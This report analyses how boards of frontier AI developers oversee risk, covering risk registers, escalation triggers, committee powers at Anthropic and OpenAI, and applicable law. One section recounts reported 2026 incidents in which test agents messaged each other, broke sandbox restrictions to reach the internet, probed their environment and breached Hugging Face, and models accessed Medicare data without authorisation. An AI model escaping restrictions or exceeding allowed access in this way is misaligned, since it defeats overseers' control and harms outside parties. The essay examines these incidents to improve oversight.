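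Even so, a board can use the arithmetic to judge its safety margin. The original plan for the theft entry would have brought the yearly chance down to 3.6%, against a limit of 5%. The chance of an attempt could therefore grow by a factor of 1.4, from 40% to 56%, before the yearly chance of theft reached the limit. A quantity that doubles every six months grows that much in one quarter. Nobody knows whether foreign services' interest in a model grows in step with its abilities, but a plan with so small a margin needs checking more than four times a year.

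Threats can change within a quarter. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic described attackers who used its model for hacking but were still "very much in the loop directing operations". By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A risk register entry on cyberattacks written after the first disclosure would have been out of date by the next quarterly meeting.

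Established review and reporting schedules are slower than this. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires auditors to reassess the risks behind their plan at least once a year and recommends a review every quarter. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months and shares them with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If an indicator doubles every four months, it could nearly triple between two reports six months apart.

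The board could meet more often. To get a report before an indicator grew by a quarter, it would need one about every 59 days if the indicator doubled every six months, every 39 days if it doubled every four months, and every 29 days if it doubled every three. Updating the whole register every month would take up the time of the people who run the safeguards, a drawback that Gomez and colleagues also see in frequent audits. A one-page monthly sheet with the main indicators would take much less of their time. But no fixed schedule would have been fast enough for the incidents of 2026.

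### Events that should trigger a report

The theft entry already contains most of the triggers a board needs, because each number in it depends on an assumption that an event could disprove. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Event | Why it changes the entry | When the directors should hear |
|---|---|---|
| The estimated chance of a serious attempt passes 56% | Even the completed original plan would leave the risk above tolerance | Before the new model goes into use |
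| More than 1 in 20 simulated thefts succeed | The company is breaking its own rule | Within a week |
| Two safeguards fail together, even without harm | The rating may assume that they fail separately | Within a day |
| An outsider finds a breach before the company does | The alarm is probably less reliable than its rating | Within a day |
| The company misses a condition on which the board accepted the risk | The board's acceptance no longer applies | The same day |

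Gomez and colleagues suggest similar events as reasons for extra audits, including safety incidents, unexpected gains in capability and a model crossing a set threshold. Their quickest formal review takes six to eight weeks, so auditors can't check the first report before it goes to the directors. That report will have to be short and incomplete, but it should state what happened, what the company has stopped, what it doesn't know yet and when the next report is due.

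Executives might object that early reports contain mistakes and that directors could overreact to them. Some reports will turn out to be false alarms, and a board that receives one every week will stop reading them. The company should therefore adjust the triggers after a few months. Executives shouldn't decide case by case whether bad news is ready for the board, because it might embarrass them.

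### How the published ratings moved

OpenAI's cyber classification for its newest models rose from High in February 2026 to Critical in September. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its Astra-class models "may have" critical cyber capabilities and applied its monitoring requirement to more of their work than it did for other models. It acted on the level it could not rule out, before it was certain. A risk register's trend arrow should work the same way, because safeguards will come late if the arrow changes only once the rating is certain.

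A board that meets quarterly would have met two or three times between those two classifications. That is very little time to approve, build and test stronger security, so the useful time to start was at the first High rating, with Critical recorded as the likely next step.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 report. OpenAI's new label shows that the inherent risk grew, while Anthropic's new rating means that Anthropic judged its safeguards had not fully kept up with the risk.

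A higher rating doesn't show whether the risk grew or the company had underestimated it. Directors need to know which, because an underestimate means the earlier ratings were wrong. Statisticians revise old figures when better data arrive. A register can do the same by keeping the rating the board originally saw next to the rating the company would now give for that date.

### How the news travelled in 2026

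The Hugging Face incident shows how long a warning can take to reach people who understand it. The dates come from OpenAI and from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent communicates with others and reaches the internet against its restrictions | One internal team at OpenAI |
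| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | The leaders of the response, who don't grasp the significance of the agents' communication |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaks | OpenAI has not connected it to its own agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data are affected | OpenAI still doesn't know that it is the source |
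| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach | OpenAI's investigators |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement | The public |

About eight weeks passed between the team's observation in May and the disclosure. The most important delay was inside the company. One team had seen that the restrictions were failing, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or why it mattered. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the evaluations resumed.

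Warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, because a company that runs huge numbers of agents presumably sees plenty of odd behaviour, most of it harmless. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's own post of the same day says they "should have", which seems fairer. An agent that reaches the internet when its restrictions forbid it has defeated a safeguard, even if it does no damage. That is a near miss, and it should have gone to the risk function in May, then to the directors when the restrictions failed again in July.

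Looking back through its logs, OpenAI also found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Either rate would have made a good KRI, but someone would have had to choose it in advance and keep the logs. In an invented audit finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company deletes important records before anyone can investigate an incident, and the auditors suggest keeping flagged sessions for a period such as 90 days. That might be too short, since OpenAI later decided to look back almost a year.

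Two employees had emailed senior executives about security months before the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. If that account is right, a better way of alerting executives would not have helped, because those who received the warning were trying to meet a launch date. A risk register would have helped only if the employees or a risk officer could have entered the concern without those executives' consent.

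OpenAI has since set clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly requires them to justify continuing. The post gives no similar deadline for telling directors.

In the second case, an OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, on 18 June. The company learned of it in August while reviewing other incidents. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That was 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*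 (2026) show further delays within the government. An urgent report, including one to the board, needs a named recipient who has agreed to act on it.

OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records, so the direct harm was small. But a board would still want to know early that a model had entered a foreign government's system. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would report future breaches immediately and review agents' testing back to November 2025.

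That review will probably make past quarters look worse. The Medicare access happened in June, before the Hugging Face attack. A register that counts incidents by discovery date would put it in August, after the company had started to tighten its controls, and might suggest that the new controls were failing. The register needs both dates, because the event date shows when the risk was high and the gap between the two shows how long the company took to find out.

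An incident at a rival is also a sensible trigger. Anthropic disclosed in July that misconfigured evaluations had let its models into real systems, and Axios reported that both Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged such intrusions in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. These disclosures suggest that other developers had the same weakness in their evaluations, and a director at any of them could reasonably have asked about it on 22 July.

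The public record contains very little about when the boards heard. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings. The committee therefore knew by then, but OpenAI did not say when it was first briefed or whether it had heard about the warning signs in May or the outage in July. A search found no published date on which OpenAI's directors learned of the Medicare access, or Anthropic's directors learned of the misconfigured evaluations. The directors may have heard within hours or weeks later. Companies could settle the question by publishing the date they first told a director about each serious incident.

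## Who oversees the register and who can stop a release

In January 2027 the company in the worked example has a more capable model and a theft risk that still scores 15. Suppose the executives want to start selling access to the model that month, which would mean running it in more data centres. Customers have already signed contracts. The chief information security officer expects the risk to be medium by March, but the risk officer thinks it will still be high. The directors can see this disagreement in the register, but somebody has to settle it, and the outcome may depend on who can dismiss whom.

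### The jobs behind a register

Four groups share the work, and a company can give each of them more or less power over a launch.

| Role | Job in the theft entry | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Proposes the rating and carries out the plan | The owner's rating goes to the board unchecked | The risk officer can put a different rating beside it |
| Chief risk officer or central risk team | Tests the evidence and reports disagreements | Reports only to the chief executive, who can dismiss them | Also reports to the board committee, which must agree to any appointment or dismissal |
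| Board risk committee | Examines the worst entries in detail | Gives advice, often after the decision | Must approve any launch that leaves a risk above tolerance |
| Full board | Sets the appetite and chooses the chief executive | Sees a summary | Sees every exception to its limits, with reasons |

The risk officer has the most delicate position. If she reports only to the chief executive, she has to tell the person who sets her pay that his launch is too risky. If she reports only to the board, the executives may stop inviting her to the meetings where they plan launches, and she would then learn of each launch too late to change it. Reporting to both lets her work alongside the executives and still go to the committee without asking them first. Requiring the committee's consent to dismiss her probably matters more than either reporting line, because otherwise the chief executive could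 respond to an unwelcome rating by replacing her.

The committee can have a right of approval, which means a launch waits until it agrees, or only a right to halt, which means the launch goes ahead unless it objects. The difference matters when the committee is busy, badly informed or split. If two of its four members want to delay the January launch and two don't, the launch is delayed under a right of approval but goes ahead under a right to halt. Executives who need approval also have a reason to bring good evidence early, whereas a late or thin report helps them if the committee can only halt a launch.

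There are decent arguments for leaving such decisions to executives. Executives know the product better, part-time directors can slow everything down, and a committee that approved a launch will find it awkward to criticise it afterwards. These are good reasons for most entries in the register, but they are much weaker when a risk is above the tolerance that the directors set, since going ahead means making an exception to the board's own rule.

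The company also has to be able to afford the delay. Sharma suggests that before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills, promises to customers and the effect on pay. If the company in the example expected the model to bring in $20 million a day (an invented figure), the delay would postpone or lose $1.8 billion in revenue, 180 times the $10 million it originally planned to spend on preventing theft. A committee that learns this just before the launch will find it very hard to refuse approval. Sharma also wants boards to decide in advance who may override a pause, require that person to record the reasons before the release, and set consequences for executives who go ahead without permission.

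### Anthropic's executives, board and Trust

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft each risk report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make their decision and afterwards send it, with the report and the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But both bodies must approve any report that relies on the argument about rivals' risks.

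Ordinarily, the directors receive the report after the executives have accepted the risk. They may receive it well after a launch, because Anthropic publishes risk reports on a schedule rather than with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, but the policy doesn't require the board to approve that analysis.

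The Responsible Scaling Officer is Anthropic's nearest equivalent to a chief risk officer, but the officer both makes decisions and checks them. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, and monitors whether the work has enough resources. This is hard to reconcile with Campos and colleagues' advice that a chief risk officer should own no risks.

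The officer appears to have a veto, since the policy gives the decision to two people. But the policy doesn't cover what happens if they disagree, or who appoints and removes the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer without anyone else's approval, the veto is much weaker.

The board's safety and risk committee currently has two members, according to the news site KSL: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Narasimhan presumably has experience holding back a profitable product for more testing, but running Novartis may limit the time he can give the committee.

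Sharma describes the committee as helping to oversee model safety and security, which is much weaker than a power to stop a release. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such decisions. The directors could presumably still overrule the chief executive, since they oversee and can replace him, but they would have to take the initiative, usually after he had decided.

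The Long-Term Benefit Trust is one step further from release decisions than the board. Its trustees can elect and remove directors but can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To stop a launch that the executives wanted, the trustees would have to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive, and the model could easily be on sale by then.

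The Trust elects four of the seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, two of those three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections and cast them as a block, so any four of them can decide how to cast those votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains.

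Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust nominates the director for one of its four seats but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. It adds that the founders will probably control the committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rules to put Daniela Amodei on it. If the committee refused consent and the seat stayed empty, the board could split three against three.

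So the Trust can choose three directors freely but needs the founders' cooperation to choose a majority. This limit has some benefit for oversight, because the seventh director, once seated, may be more independent than anyone else on the board. Apparently, neither the Trust nor the founders can remove that director alone. In a close vote on a release, that director could decide the result.

The founders' votes can protect a decision to delay a launch, because an angry investor can't vote the Amodeis off the board. The same votes protect the founders if they want to launch and the safety staff don't. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, KSL reports, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will also make it hard for investors to replace the board quickly.

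Outside shareholders could do little if the trustees neglected their job. Sharma explains that to enforce the trust agreement in court, they need at least 10% of the voting power of a defined group of shares. They must have held it for a year and keep it until the case ends. At KSL's valuation of $1.5 trillion, such a stake would probably cost $100 billion or more. The trustees, the company and the founders have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but they are mostly the people an outsider would be complaining about.

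### OpenAI's committee and the deal with California

OpenAI's process is quite similar. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject under the *Preparedness Framework*. Stokel-Walker writes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The advisory group can't block a launch by itself, and some of its members may lead teams that want the launch.

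OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and has much more power than Anthropic's committee. At first, when OpenAI set it up in May 2024, it only made recommendations to the board, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024).

Its present position comes largely from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. A nonprofit had controlled the business since its early days, and this made it hard to raise money. The business became a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the shares. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI promised in return:

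- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company, and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the board receives.
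- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If they can't agree on what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

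OpenAI's committee therefore has both a right of approval and a right to halt. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, called this a "pretty active role" in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and thought such oversight unusual for a minority shareholder. The right to halt also addresses a weakness of capability thresholds. A model may stay below every threshold because the tests missed something, and the committee can still stop it without proving that it crossed one.

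The agreement should be fairly durable. Neither side can end it alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to certain large changes, such as changing the company's mission or giving up its sole right to appoint the directors.

The committee's power over models that OpenAI hasn't released is less clear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, so halting a release would not have stopped them. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so its approval right may have covered the decision to resume those evaluations in July. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of the restructuring's critics, points out that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The coalition wants OpenAI to publish the contract wording that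 gives the committee its approval right. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI needs the committee's consent to restart a dangerous test.

Employees might not be able to tell from OpenAI's own policy who can stop a release. The Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, and the Not For Private Gain coalition notes that it doesn't reflect the committee's move to the nonprofit or the committee's power to stop a deployment. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a second framework, written to meet new laws, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). According to the coalition, the second framework leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

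The committee may also lack the means to check what executives tell it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without its own analysts, the committee would depend on the ratings and test results that executives choose to send. The memorandum gives the nonprofit the right to demand such staff, so this should be easy to fix.

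OpenAI also promised to set up an Audit and Risk Committee on its board. A register entry on stolen model weights could go to that committee as a business risk or to the Safety and Security Committee as a danger to the public, and each might assume the other was handling it. It helps that the chair of the safety committee can attend both, but someone should still decide which committee is responsible for each entry.

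### Shared directors and Paul Christiano

In early September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so they had to supervise decisions they were helping to make. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website, according to Not For Private Gain. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The memorandum requires shared directors to take annual training, provided partly by the company's chief compliance officer, on their duties to each board.

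California and Delaware had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. About seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who had led its alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

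His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition that at least two directors, including the committee's chair, not be on the company's board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's slightly different wording calls for at least one "current" nonprofit director besides the chair. It seems pedantic to read this as excluding anyone who wasn't already on the board in October 2025, and a newcomer with his expertise probably does more for oversight than an existing director who gave up a seat on the company's board.

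In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. His figures are not for OpenAI alone, but even if OpenAI accounted for only a hundredth of the 4%, its share would be 1 in 2,500, four times the yearly limit in the worked example. An executive who gives this committee a rating of "very low" should expect at least one member to ask for a number.

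### How the powers compare

The table covers the ordinary process for releasing a model at each company.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who rates the risk? | Internal experts, who draft the risk report | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who accepts the risk that remains? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a designated alternative, subject to the safety committee's approval right |
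| Who else can stop a release? | The board, by overruling or replacing the chief executive | The safety committee, directly |
| Who can remove the person who stops it? | The board can remove the chief executive; the policy doesn't cover the Responsible Scaling Officer | Presumably the nonprofit's board, for committee members |

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in the third row and has a gap in the fourth. The nonprofit must warn California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require a warning before the committee's members change. Directors who sit on both boards and want a launch could presumably replace a member who objects without changing the committee's authority. Delaware's attorney general receives notice of significant changes in governance, which might cover this. Requiring notice, with reasons, before any member leaves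 the committee involuntarily would be a clearer safeguard.

In the January dispute, a director of Anthropic could weigh the $1.8 billion against the danger to the public, while a director of OpenAI would have to ignore the money. OpenAI's rule is stricter, but a determined director could avoid it by arguing that a delay would be bad for humanity because it would let a careless rival take the lead. The committee should at least make directors put that argument in writing, with the evidence about the rival.

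Power can be more concentrated than at either company. The Straits Times contrasts Anthropic's seven founders with SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models and whose share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk. It also reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Shareholder pressure that takes years is too slow to help a risk officer who objects to a launch planned for next month.

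### Powers and the people who hold them

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used one of the strongest powers a board can have when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that he returned within a week, after a campaign by Microsoft, other investors and employees who held valuable shares. Most of the directors who had removed him left. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

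A sceptic could conclude that charters and committees hardly matter, because the people with the money and the skilled staff will get their way regardless. Frazier has a milder worry about Anthropic's Trust, and calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic's own board chose the first five when the company set up the Trust in 2023. The trustees choose their successors, and have since appointed Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The founders therefore helped pick the people who began choosing their overseers. The supply of suitable people may also be small, since Christiano was one of the first five trustees.

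The events of 2023 seem to support a narrower conclusion, that directors are more likely to use a power, and to keep their seats afterwards, if it is no more drastic than the problem requires. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everyone whose wealth or job depends on him, and outsiders couldn't easily check the directors' complaint about his candour. Delaying a release by a month threatens much less, and the directors can point to a limit they set in advance and a rating that exceeds it.

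By that standard, OpenAI's committee has the more usable power today, and its chair has testified that it formally requested delays twice. Anthropic's Trust has power closer to what OpenAI's board had in 2023. It can change who sits on the board, but it normally can't change a launch date. The trustees do have the advantage of no financial interest in the company, whereas most of the people who might overrule OpenAI's committee also help run the business.

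Formal powers can affect decisions even when nobody uses them. If executives need the committee's consent in January, they will probably start collecting evidence in October, and the security team may get funding sooner. Without such powers, even a committee with good members depends on executives being willing to listen.

The character of the people in charge matters most where the rules have gaps, and Anthropic and OpenAI could both close some of those gaps without finding better people. Anthropic could publish who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer and require the safety and risk committee's consent to dismiss that officer. OpenAI could publish the contract that grants the approval right and give the committee its own analysts.

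Outsiders would still struggle to tell whether the overseers were doing their job. Aprill notes how little these companies have to disclose about their governance, and Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results." Each committee could start by publishing each year how many releases it examined, how many it delayed and how many ratings it changed. If a committee delayed no releases and changed no ratings, it might be receiving excellent proposals or it might not be testing them, and its members should have to explain which.

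## What laws and agreements require of the board

Suppose the directors in the worked example approve the January launch while the theft risk still scores 15, and in February a foreign intelligence service copies the weights. Whether anyone could hold the directors to account depends mostly on where the company is incorporated, where it sells its models and what it has publicly promised.

### The duty to oversee in Delaware

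Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors owe. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. In 1996 a Delaware judge reviewing a settlement involving the health care company Caremark wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. The state's Supreme Court adopted this standard in 2006, and lawsuits over this duty are known as Caremark claims.

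Richards, Layton & Finger's *What Is Oversight?* (2019) describes two ways directors can breach the duty. The first is to have "utterly failed" to set up a system for reporting the most important risks to the board, and a board with no register, no safety committee and no regular reports is exposed to that claim. The second is to set up a system and then not monitor it, which a plaintiff could allege if the board read "15, above tolerance" for four quarters and never responded. In both cases, the plaintiff has to show bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. A sincere but clumsy effort usually protects them, so relying on a misleading scoring grid probably wouldn't be a breach.

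Courts look more closely at how boards oversee risks central to the business. The leading case, Marchand v. Barnhill, concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, which had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three customers. The company recalled all its products, closed its factories for months and needed rescue financing to survive, according to Mondaq (2019). A stockholder sued the directors and lost, but in June 2019 a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court revived the case (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*).

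The court considered food safety "mission critical" for Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. The complaint alleged that no board committee dealt with food safety, that managers had no instructions to report on it regularly, and that the board had no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received worrying inspection results, but the minutes didn't show that they had told the directors. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food safety rules and that managers had kept the board informed about operations. The court thought this was evidence of the managers' actions, not the board's. The law-firm memo *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) concludes that directors may breach their duties simply by leaving compliance entirely to management.

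Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft in 2021, when it allowed Boeing's stockholders to sue the directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, and no committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The complaint alleged that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a threat to the company's reputation. A frontier developer could be in a similar position if it lists catastrophic misuse in its risk register but sends the register only to an audit committee worried about lawsuits.

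Stockholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect the board's minutes, and some of the papers the board used, before they sue. A judge deciding whether to let a case proceed may infer that a discussion missing from the minutes never happened. Delaware has no checklist for board minutes, but a useful minute for the theft entry might read: "The entry scores 15, above tolerance. The risk officer does not expect it to reach medium by March. The committee asked for tests starting from an administrator's account, and voted three to one to accept the risk until 31 January." This would protect the directors much more than a minute that reads "The board discussed AI safety."

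Candid minutes also prove that the directors knew about the risk, which a plaintiff would need to show, so some lawyers will prefer short minutes. But Blue Bell's directors were in trouble because they had no record at all. A board that knows about a risk and has recorded sensible reasons for its response is in a fairly strong position.

Caremark claims remain very hard to win, even after Marchand. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes a description of them as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The judges in Marchand and Boeing were deciding only whether the cases could continue, so they assumed that the allegations were true. Marchand then settled for $60 million and Boeing for $237.5 million, and no court found the directors liable.

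An AI company's directors may face even less risk of liability, because food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulations, and Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for business risks that break no law. The closest precedent for the theft entry is SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to reach its customers. A lawsuit alleged that its board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, finding that the directors' weak oversight did not amount to bad faith, partly because the company had broken no specific law and partly because the board had at least assigned the subject to committees.

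Damages in a Caremark claim also cover only the company's own losses, not the harm a catastrophe does to other people, because the stockholder sues on the company's behalf. If stolen model weights helped someone make a pathogen, the families of the dead would get nothing from such a claim and would have to sue separately.

Executives can be sued too. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility. A chief information security officer who hid from the board that the company's defenses against theft had failed tests could be liable even if the directors were not.

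### What public benefit status adds

When directors of a public benefit corporation weigh profit against the public's interests, Delaware's statute protects their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Anthropic's directors therefore have wide discretion to accept the $1.8 billion cost of a 90-day delay in the worked example, and nearly as much discretion to launch, since the statute doesn't specify how much weight safety should get.

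Directors of ordinary companies can also delay a launch on the grounds that a disaster would be bad for stockholders. Public benefit status matters most when a safeguard would cost stockholders more than it could save them. This is plausible when the harm would fall almost entirely on people other than stockholders.

Only stockholders can enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If Anthropic is listed and valued at $1.5 trillion, 2% would cost $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, and many investment funds could afford it. Enforcing the balance is far easier than enforcing the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but a stockholder would still have to persuade a court that almost no sensible director would have made the decision.

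The statute also requires the company to tell stockholders, at least every two years, how it has promoted its public benefit. The company doesn't have to publish this statement, have it checked by an outsider or keep anything like a risk register. OpenAI's stricter rule about ignoring profit comes from its agreement with California, not from its corporate form.

### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice is much more specific about who is responsible for what. Commitment 8 requires a signatory to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. The right-hand column shows an arrangement the Code presumes to be good enough.

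| Responsibility | Work involved | Presumed to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and checking their work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run those activities |
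| Assurance | Advising the overseers on whether the system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

This is essentially the three lines model with a board above the three lines. The rule for the third row is useful because it stops a head of research from acting as the company's independent check on research. Whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer meets it depends on what else the officer runs. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to its nonprofit but could count as an independent body.

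Commitment 8 also requires that people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. It lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk. A risk officer who learns of launches too late to comment, or whose bonus depends on them, could cite this part of the Code in a dispute with the chief executive.

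The framework must describe how the company has allocated the four responsibilities, as well as existing and planned safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each update needs a dated changelog with reasons, which would make it harder to narrow the description of a risk without anyone noticing.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

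The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act by demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, powers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require a board risk committee, so lacking one wouldn't automatically be illegal, but it would weaken a Code signatory's evidence of compliance, and the Commission would probably ask more questions.

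### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

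These developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights and the "internal governance practices" that ensure this happens. That list doesn't mention the board, so a company could give the whole job to its executives. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it arranges another reasonable schedule. A board could sensibly ask to see that summary alongside its quarterly register.

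Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the company might not have to report the February theft until someone had used the model to hurt people. Signatories of the EU Code should report such a theft within five days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

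SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company's private register rated theft "high" while its public report called the same risk "very low", the state's attorney general would have reason to ask whether the public report was misleading. The penalty for each violation is up to $1 million, far less than the $20 million a day that the model in the worked example would earn.

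New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely on frameworks and governance, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a vague limit on risk by banning the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

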